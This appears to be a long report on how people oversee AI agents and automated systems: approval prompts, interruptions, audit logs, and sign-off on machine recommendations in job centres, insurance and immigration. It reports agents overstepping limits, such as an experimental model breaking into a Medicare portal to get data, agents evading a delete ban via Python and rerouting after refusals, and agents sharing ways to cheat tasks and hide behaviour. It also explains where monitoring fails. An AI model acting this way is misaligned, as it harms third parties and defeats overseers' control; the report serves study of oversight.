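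The answers are not entirely consistent, because 70.1 percent said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. The participants also came from the researchers' contacts and from online groups, so they may care about permissions more than most programmers do.

Many practitioners say they check some requests more closely than others. In the survey, 76.6 percent do this for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent for unexpected requests. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of prompts, but it works only if dangerous requests stand out from routine ones.

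An approval prompt often doesn't show what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that assembles a program written in the programming language Rust. If one of the outside components the program relies on is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key and change their shell settings, but the prompt would show only `cargo build`. Likewise, `python3 setup.py` looks like an ordinary installation step, but approving it permits whatever the file `setup.py` contains. The user could read the file first, but that would take several minutes instead of one second.

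Long commands cause a different problem. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a small script, packed into a few lines, that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. One option was to approve the script and not be asked again about `sed -i`, the part that edits the file. A user who chose this option to get through the prompt would also have approved later `sed -i` edits to files unrelated to the task.

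Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or were open to such misuse. They judged the user's review, or the lack of one, to be a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The researchers think the two problems are linked, because frequent, uninformative prompts push people to allow everything.

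The reports can't show how often prompts fail in ordinary use. People don't usually post about a command they correctly refused, and 83 of the reports describe weaknesses in a product without any demonstrated harm. Even an attentive user might have missed the danger in some of the 80 automatic approvals, since the prompt would have shown the same opaque command.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what approval prompts display. The most informative displays are plans and side-by-side views of a file before and after an edit, but most prompts in products show a single command as one raw line. A technical user may be able to judge that line, but other people usually can't. Some products show even less and ask only whether to allow "this action".

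Poor information can't explain the result of the seeded test, however. Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, so a tester with professional experience should have recognised most of them on reading. More likely, many testers didn't read the prompt, in which case clearer wording would do little to help, or they read it and didn't think their answer mattered.

Both problems predate AI. Salerno and colleagues cite 2012 research which found that Android users paid little attention to the permissions apps requested and understood them poorly. They also cite work which found that the presentation of browser warnings and security dialogs changed how people responded, and a 2018 study that found habituation to repeated warnings. Agents add a complication because they make up commands as they work, whereas a phone app asks for access to a known resource, such as the camera.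 The user has to judge both what a command will do and whether the task calls for it.

People handle approval prompts better when they can understand the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. Prompts described each action in plain words, including any recipient or amount of money. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the tasks and approved 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

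| Unrequested action | Approved by those asked about every action |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

The two experiments differ in almost everything besides the wording of the prompts, so the gap between 59.6 and 13.6 percent can't be credited to the plain wording alone. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved refusal, so anyone checking soon found one to refuse. They also judged whether an action fitted the task, not whether it was dangerous. Even under these favourable conditions, about one in three participants approved a permanent deletion that nobody had asked for.

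A second group of 35 people in Yan's experiment first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group without rules. Even counting the actions their rules blocked automatically, they stopped only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. If the result holds up, inviting people to set rules in advance may make them more lenient with later requests, perhaps because they feel they have already dealt with the risk.

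Refusing a prompt doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same result. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and tried another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Agents generally look for an alternative when a user blocks a step. This is helpful if the user objected only to the command, but not if they objected to the result, and a "no" button doesn't let them specify which they meant.

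### Interrupting instead of approving

Users who turn prompts off can still oversee an agent by watching it and stopping it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also stopped the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (uninterrupted stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5 percent for new users with around ten sessions.

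Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But some interruptions replace refusals and don't represent extra vigilance. A user who is asked to approve each step can refuse one and rarely needs to interrupt, whereas without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent the user had already received enough help, in another 7 percent the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5 percent the user had changed the requirements. Many of these interruptions are a normal part of directing work and would occur even if the agent never did anything harmful.

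Other factors could explain the difference between new and experienced users, and Anthropic raises some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the product's settings at the time had everyone start with prompts turned on. Users with long records were also unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also compared automatic approval and interruption each against experience, so the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

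Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so there may have been less to correct. A change in the number of interventions doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. Measuring that would require a seeded test of interruption, in which an agent running without approval prompts begins to do something wrong while its user is free to stop it.

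Other evidence suggests that an overseer's activity is not a reliable sign of effective oversight. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* kept running tests and inspecting their agents' outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, some respondents monitored agents closely and some hardly at all. 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and some must have.

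Experienced users are probably overseeing their agents differently, and on some tasks better. A programmer who reads the finished changes sees what the agent did to the project, which one-line prompts would have shown only in fragments. Programming suits this approach because people can test code before they release it. Anthropic acknowledges that this approach may not work well in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

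Interruption is weakest where harm is immediate and permanent, because a prompt comes before the action but a user can interrupt only after noticing that something has gone wrong. In the file-damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83 percent of users noticed the harm at once, yet 40 percent of the damage was beyond recovery. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions that agents take through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would take about four irreversible actions in every 500. Users can write rules in advance that forbid such actions, and Claude Code enforces these rules even in bypass mode. But a rule has to match the command that the agent uses, and Zhong and colleagues found agents that got around a ban on the usual delete command by deleting files with Python.

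## Audit logs and who reads them

Approval prompts and interruptions let an overseer stop an agent while it works. An audit log records what a system did, and it is usually useful afterwards, when someone can still limit the damage, warn the people affected or prevent a repeat. For that to happen, the system has to record the event, someone has to keep the record, a person or a program has to review it, and someone has to act on the findings. A company's statement that it logs everything its agents do covers only the first of these steps.

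### What an agent's log contains

An agent's log is a time-stamped list of entries. It normally begins with the task. For each round of work, it then records the model's message, the tool called, the exact command or web request, and the result. It may also include the reasoning text, the user's answers to approval prompts, and the model version. The results can take up most of the space, because an agent that opens a file or web page may copy all of it into the log.

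A session of 300 rounds that added 400 words per round would produce a 120,000-word log. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take more than eight hours, most of them spent on ordinary steps. A harmful step can also look ordinary unless the reader remembers an earlier one. For example, a request to a website may look routine to a reader who has forgotten that the site refused a similar request 50 entries before. Putting the entries in a more helpful order can shorten the work, but someone still has to open the log.

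A company that trains agents cannot have people read all of its records. OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for unintended activity by its agents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post relaying reporting by the Guardian, says the company estimated that one person reading nonstop would need about 66 million years. The estimate treats all the data as plain English text, which it surely isn't, but even a thousandth of it would be far too much for people to read. OpenAI therefore uses AI to sift the records. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) also puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month.

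Reading a random sample takes much less work, and it works for common faults. If one run in 100 goes wrong in some way, a person who reads 300 runs has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example. Rare faults are much harder to find this way. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) report in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that one person briefed on OpenAI's review estimated it had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The review covered billions of runs. If each incident were a single run and there were one billion runs in total, staff who read a million at random would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the incidents. Some incidents involved many agents, which improves the odds, but a targeted search makes more sense, such as OpenAI's search for runs in which a model changed a website or used passwords and other credentials.

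People still have to check the runs that a targeted search flags. A program that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless runs would give them 100,000 false alarms per billion. The use rate of a log therefore has two parts: the share of records that software screens and the share of flagged records that people examine, which can be close to zero even when software screens every record.

Anthropic's evidence to an Australian parliamentary committee in October shows why such figures are hard to interpret. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models and found no unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Software must have done nearly all of that reading. The review rate can't be calculated without the total number of transcripts,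 and the figure doesn't show how many intrusions the review would have missed. A seeded error test could show that by planting records of known intrusions among the transcripts and counting how many the review found.

### Looking for trouble and looking into it

Logs can be used to find problems or to explain known ones. A hospital privacy officer checks each week's access records for staff who opened a neighbour's file, while a crash investigator plays back the cockpit voice recorder to help explain what happened. Nearly all cockpit recordings are overwritten without anyone hearing them, yet the recorders are worth carrying. A log kept for investigations can therefore be worthwhile even if it is almost never read, but it needs to be complete, to survive and to be available to investigators.

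But investigators open such a log only after something else, such as a crash, a complaint or an outage, alerts them to a problem. An agent that quietly copies data may cause none of these. A company that presents its logs as a way of detecting misconduct therefore needs to show that a person or program routinely reviews them and recognises any misconduct they record, not just that it could use them to reconstruct an incident.

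The large reviews of 2026 began when one known incident led companies to search old records for others. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. Seetharaman and colleagues report that the incident prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search too, and that they found similar behaviour by their own agents. Their records already contained enough evidence to find it.

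Outside researchers, who had no access to OpenAI's logs, uncovered many of the incidents involving its agents. The company had failed to notice several of them for months. One group found that agents had taken over a mostly defunct German wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. These discoveries are evidence that OpenAI's routine review missed incidents, but they don't show what share it missed. Outsiders can find only incidents that leave public traces, and they can't count the ones that OpenAI's monitoring caught early and the company never disclosed.

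Routine review by machine also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This kind of monitoring can catch misconduct soon after it starts, which a search of old records can't do.

### Rules for keeping and rules for reading

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about keeping logs than about reading them. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer,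 the organisation that uses the system.

The security rule issued under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, health insurers and many of their contractors to have procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity, such as audit logs".

| Step | EU AI Act | US health-privacy security rule |
|---|---|---|
| Record | High-risk systems must log events automatically | Organisations must record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data |
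| Keep | At least six months | No set period for the raw logs |
| Review | Deployers must monitor how the system operates, with no schedule for reading logs | Regular review, with no definition of "regular" |
| Act | Deployers must report risks and suspend use | Organisations must respond to suspected security incidents |

The AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and providers may instruct deployers to read the logs. But a deployer could meet the retention duty by keeping its logs for six months without ever opening them, and monitor the system in some other way.

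The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these duties for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A rule that requires organizations to review their audit logs, not just keep them, lets a regulator act when they fail to do so. Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital operator in Florida, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a case with the US health department. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day for a year, and nobody had noticed. The department's complaints included Memorial's failure to review its activity records regularly.

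An organisation can still satisfy a reading rule by reviewing its logs perfunctorily. An employee who scrolls through a list every Friday and ticks a box has carried out a regular review, and the tick looks the same whether or not the list contained signs of an intruder. Alerts can make reviewing depend less on that employee's attention. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, advised organisations to make sure they can review, audit and if necessary reverse an AI agent's actions, and suggested measures such as live monitoring and alerts for unusual behaviour (ASD, 2026). This is guidance, and an organisation that can review an agent's actions may never do so.

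Protecting customers' privacy can conflict with keeping logs. Orr could not tell the Australian committee whether Anthropic's customers had used its models on government systems, and cited the company's "zero data retention" policy. Under such arrangements, an AI company doesn't store a customer's conversations, which protects the customer's secrets but leaves the company with nothing to search later. Reviewers must then rely on logs that the customer kept or on the records of the system that the agent accessed.

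### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. Journalist Kathy Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

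Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Services Australia runs the portal.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
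| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 |

Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in San Francisco.

The recording evidently worked. OpenAI's email described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and mentioned a small test file that the model had created and read back. The company had kept the record for the eight weeks until its security team documented the breach.

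The earliest review in the timeline is the retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that followed the Hugging Face incident. Someone may have looked at the run before then, since the timeline comes from the Australian government's papers, which would mention an earlier check inside OpenAI only if the company had told the government about it. The dates fit both the possibility that a monitor screened the run in June and missed the intrusion and the possibility that no monitor was watching. They don't show that any particular person neglected a log they were supposed to read.

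There is clearer evidence about how long OpenAI took to act. It sent its email at least 29 days after documenting the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company says it had meant to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, and accepts that it should have shared its initial findings with them earlier. A full report is more useful to the recipient, but the vulnerability went unreported in the meantime.

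The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. This routine review also worked, though slowly. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, even though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. These delays matter for the response, but 83 of the 88 days between the breach and the confirmation had passed before the email arrived.

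OpenAI's account of what the log contained also changed. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have found them on further review, or it may have used the word differently in the two texts. The difference matters because an agency that believes no credentials have leaked has less reason to replace them.

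Weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI discovered through the same search that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June, including non-public historical data on bushfires. This time it informed the state government after a 48-hour review. If OpenAI deleted its records after 90 days, those from June would already have been gone.

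## Officials and professionals who sign off on machine recommendations

Programmers can switch approval prompts off, but job-centre clerks, insurance doctors and immigration caseworkers have less choice, because reviewing the machine's recommendations is part of their job. They often override very few of them. A low override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, as critics tend to conclude, that the system is good, or that overriding it is too much trouble.

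The table gives invented figures for three offices. Each handles 1,000 recommendations and changes ten, so all three have an override rate of 1 percent.

| | Good system | Passive reviewers | Costly overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong ones the reviewers recognise | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| Wrong ones the reviewers change | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong ones that go through | 0 | 190 | 190 |

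Planted errors would quickly identify the good system, because its reviewers would change nearly all of them, while those in the other offices would change about one in 20. Other evidence is needed to tell passive reviewers from discouraged ones. Discouraged reviewers spend long enough on each case to have read it, and if someone asked them in confidence, they could point to three quarters of the planted errors. Reminders to pay attention would not help them, since their problem is what happens after they spot a mistake.

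Comparing overrides with later outcomes also helps, but the decision may cause the outcome. If a job centre offers someone no training because it rates them as hard to employ, and they stay out of work, the record will seem to confirm the rating.

### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile. People in profile II were eligible for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. About 65 percent of people were assigned to profile II, 33 percent to profile III and 2 percent to profile I, according to a 2018 article by Niklas for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

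Clerks reportedly changed the algorithm's profile in about 0.6 percent of cases. Part of the reason is probably that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, as Niklas notes. A change may also have brought little benefit. In 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13 percent of registered unemployed people received any such help. If places stayed that scarce, moving someone to profile II would often have given them only the right to apply.

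The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers, and a clerk who expected a bad profile could have picked a different answer, changing the profile without anyone recording an override.

None of this shows how many profiles were wrong. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, collected statistics from 100 job centres for a 2015 report and interviewed officials and unemployed people. The group called for a right to appeal against the result. Without appeals, there was no record of successful complaints to compare with the clerks' overrides.

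Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later found that the profiling violated data protection standards, and the government then withdrew the system. The ruling rested on procedural grounds, so it doesn't settle whether the clerks had been passive.

### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

A very short time per case can be enough to show that a professional did not review the case before signing off. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The records showed that over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

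Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software compared the diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. Former employees said doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches without seeing the patient's file, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

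One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, roughly five years of full-time work, so nobody could have planned this workload to allow careful review. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the PxDx system, told reporters that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

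Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but would not elaborate. In a later statement, the company described PxDx as simple code-matching software rather than AI, and said it speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures (Cigna, 2023). It added that the review comes after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it.

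If the former employees are right about the 1.2 seconds, the doctor's signature could add almost nothing to the list, because a doctor who hasn't opened a patient's file can't know whether that patient is an exception to it. The figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a well-made list could be right nearly every time.

Appeals are a poor guide to the number of mistakes. An internal Cigna document estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal. Suppose 30 percent of the denials were wrong, people were equally likely to appeal correct and incorrect denials, and every deserving appeal succeeded. Cigna would reverse only 1.5 percent of its denials, and the system would look very accurate. The bills were typically for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew many patients would pay instead of appealing.

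Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, according to The Hospitalist, arguing that it had failed to give insurance claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their legal claims and let others go ahead.

### How an interface prices disagreement

The UK's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement steps, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator. Privacy International is a campaign group arguing a case, but its complaint relies largely on training manuals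 that the Home Office released.

Caseworkers can accept a recommendation without explanation, but to reject one they have to choose a reason from a drop-down menu. A written explanation is optional, although some accounts describe it as compulsory. After rejecting a recommendation, caseworkers also have to update other Home Office databases. For several kinds of recommendation, they have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance.

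Privacy International argues that these features encourage caseworkers to rubber-stamp recommendations. According to the manuals, the menu is meant to help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data. The Home Office told the ICO, the regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Both sides could be right, because a menu designed to collect feedback still takes time to fill in, and that could encourage caseworkers to accept.

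A simple model shows how that time can matter. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *c* the extra minutes that a rejection takes, and *L* the minutes of trouble the reviewer expects if a wrong acceptance comes back. A reviewer who cared only about saving time would reject when

*p* > *c* / *L*

If rejecting a recommendation takes one extra minute and a mistake would later take ten minutes of the reviewer's time (*L*), the reviewer rejects whenever the chance of error seems to be above 10 percent. If rejecting takes four extra minutes, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Most officials also care about the person in the file, which has the same effect as a larger *L*. But *L* will be small if reviewers seldom have to deal with their mistakes, and Privacy International says that the people concerned get no meaningful information about the tool and cannot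 make representations about its recommendations. The extra time may even discourage reviewers from reading the file, since those who don't expect to reject anything have little reason to look for faults.

Choosing a reason from a menu takes only seconds, and there is no direct measurement of its effect. The Home Office's evaluation of a pilot noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. This could mean that the menu discouraged rejections, but it could equally mean that the recommendations were better than the old ones. The evaluation also found that users picked "not listed" disproportionately often, either because the menu lacked the reasons they had in mind or because this was the fastest way through it. Accepting one kind of recommendation also takes extra work, since a caseworker who agrees that someone should report to the authorities digitally then has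 to set this up by hand.

A second Home Office tool, which advised on people who wore GPS ankle tags as a condition of immigration bail, made one kind of disagreement much harder. According to Privacy International, it could recommend only that they keep the tag or move to a handheld tracker, and its forms had no standard text for ending tracking altogether. Between May and August 2023, when the tool was used for every quarterly review, officials carried out 1,768 reviews and ended tracking in 0.9 percent of them, or about 16 cases. The low rate may be due to caseworkers' reluctance to end tracking or to the software's design, or tracking may have been justified in nearly every case. Figures from before the tool was introduced would help to distinguish between these explanations.

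The Home Office says it dropped this second tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it saved effort, although Privacy International cites a May 2024 letter that mentions an automated recommendation. The complaint has not ended IPIC so far. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) listed it in October 2026 among the AI tools on trial or in use in the immigration system.

### Drug alerts and drafted replies

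In medicine, software often checks the doctor rather than the other way round. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the prescribing system may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The unused check here is the software's warning, so the concern is a high override rate rather than a low one.

It is also just as ambiguous. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied about 157,000 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 53 percent. The researchers then judged whether a sample of the overrides had been appropriate, and about half were. The average hides a striking contrast:

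| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians dismissed allergy alerts and kidney-related alerts equally often. They were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts, perhaps because many recorded allergies are out of date or minor, but nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney-related ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have treated the two types alike.

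Doctors also review text that AI writes for them, including replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all the ones they used needed editing first. This looks like attentive review, because passive doctors would have sent many more drafts unedited.

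But doctors can edit a draft without checking whether it is correct. Several of the studies measured how much text the doctors changed, which is a poor measure of checking because correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" takes one keystroke, while adding a warmer greeting may take 20. The drafts were usually longer than doctors' own replies, so much of the editing may have been trimming.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors answer messages in a simulated records system using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. For each faulty draft, most of the doctors missed the error and more than a third sent the draft unchanged. Only one doctor addressed all four errors.

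Twenty doctors is a small sample, and no real patient was waiting for the reply. In clinics, where doctors use few of the drafts, they may also avoid the faulty ones by writing their own replies. Still, the results are compatible with the pilots, because doctors can edit most drafts for tone and length but miss a clinical mistake in the text they keep.

AI scribes draft the record of a consultation from a recording. The doctor is better placed to check this draft, because they were in the room and can compare it with their memory. That advantage shrinks if the doctor signs a whole day's notes in the evening, and it is smallest for omissions, because nothing in the draft reminds the doctor of a missing symptom.

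### Reviewers who found the errors

Some professional reviewers do catch mistakes. In 2022, Cigna denied payment for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to check for one. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This case doesn't show how often appeals succeed, and few patients would have pressed on for seven months after a blood test, but it does show that the evidence was available to any reviewer who opened the file.

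Home Office staff have also found many faults when assigned to look for them. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers have had a tool that uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. In the pilot, the department removed 9 percent of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. In later spot checks, 45 of 203 summaries failed, or 22 percent, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

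These reviewers seem to have been effective, but they checked very few of the summaries. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, found that the department's experts had checked 0.3 percent of those made between April and July. If the 22 percent failure rate is typical, about 220 of every 1,000 unchecked summaries would fail the same test. Caseworkers would have to catch those by comparing the summary with the transcript, which uses up some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

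The best evidence that ordinary front-line staff can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls about suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate. For a time the system miscalculated some of the scores, which accidentally tested whether staff would catch errors in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

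They did not catch every wrong score, and the study can't show exactly what made them doubt the ones they rejected. But they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had formed a view of the case independent of the score. By contrast, a Cigna doctor signing 50 denials at a time had nothing to compare the software's answer with.

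## Why available checks go unused

An overseer may skip a check because their attention has lapsed or because the check seems to take more effort than it is worth. A break or a shorter queue may help in the first case, but it won't change the mind of a user who has decided that opening sources is a waste of time. That user would need checks that take less effort, or would have to bear more of the losses from errors.

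### Lapses of attention

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before chatbots existed, mostly with pilots and control-room operators. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and connects complacency with automation bias, giving attention a central role in both. Complacency means monitoring an automated process too little, and it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that the machine did not flag (omission errors) and to follow wrong advice (commission errors).

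Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. According to the review, practice alone does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experience may even make some errors more likely. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. It also describes how US Patriot missile crews mistakenly engaged a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three people. The operators accepted the system's threat classification even though they had seen that it was unreliable. But hesitating over a real missile could also have led to deaths, so inattention does not fully explain their decision.

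People searching images for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this low-prevalence effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Overseers of AI systems may be susceptible too, since serious errors and dangerous commands are usually rare.

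Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and mainly blame mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Caruso, Fox and colleagues analyse criterion shifts, in which searchers require stronger evidence before they report a rare target (*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, 2026). Such a shift can be sensible, because if only one bag in a thousand contains a weapon, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless.

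Haste may also explain why overseers leave checks unused. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they correct many of their misses if they get the chance. Someone who approves an agent's command usually doesn't get that chance, because the agent runs it at once.

### Looking without seeing

Most records of overseers' behaviour don't show whether an overseer failed to open a check or failed to take in what it showed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, designed an experiment that could distinguish the two. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while doing two side tasks. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave 42 of the students a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm it stayed hidden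 until a student clicked on them and then appeared for ten seconds, so the software recorded each step of the check. The researchers had worked out in advance which steps each diagnosis required.

While the aid was right, the students completed an average of 93.5 percent of the necessary steps. When it then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

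Unopened readings explain fewer than half of these errors, because 11 of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not.

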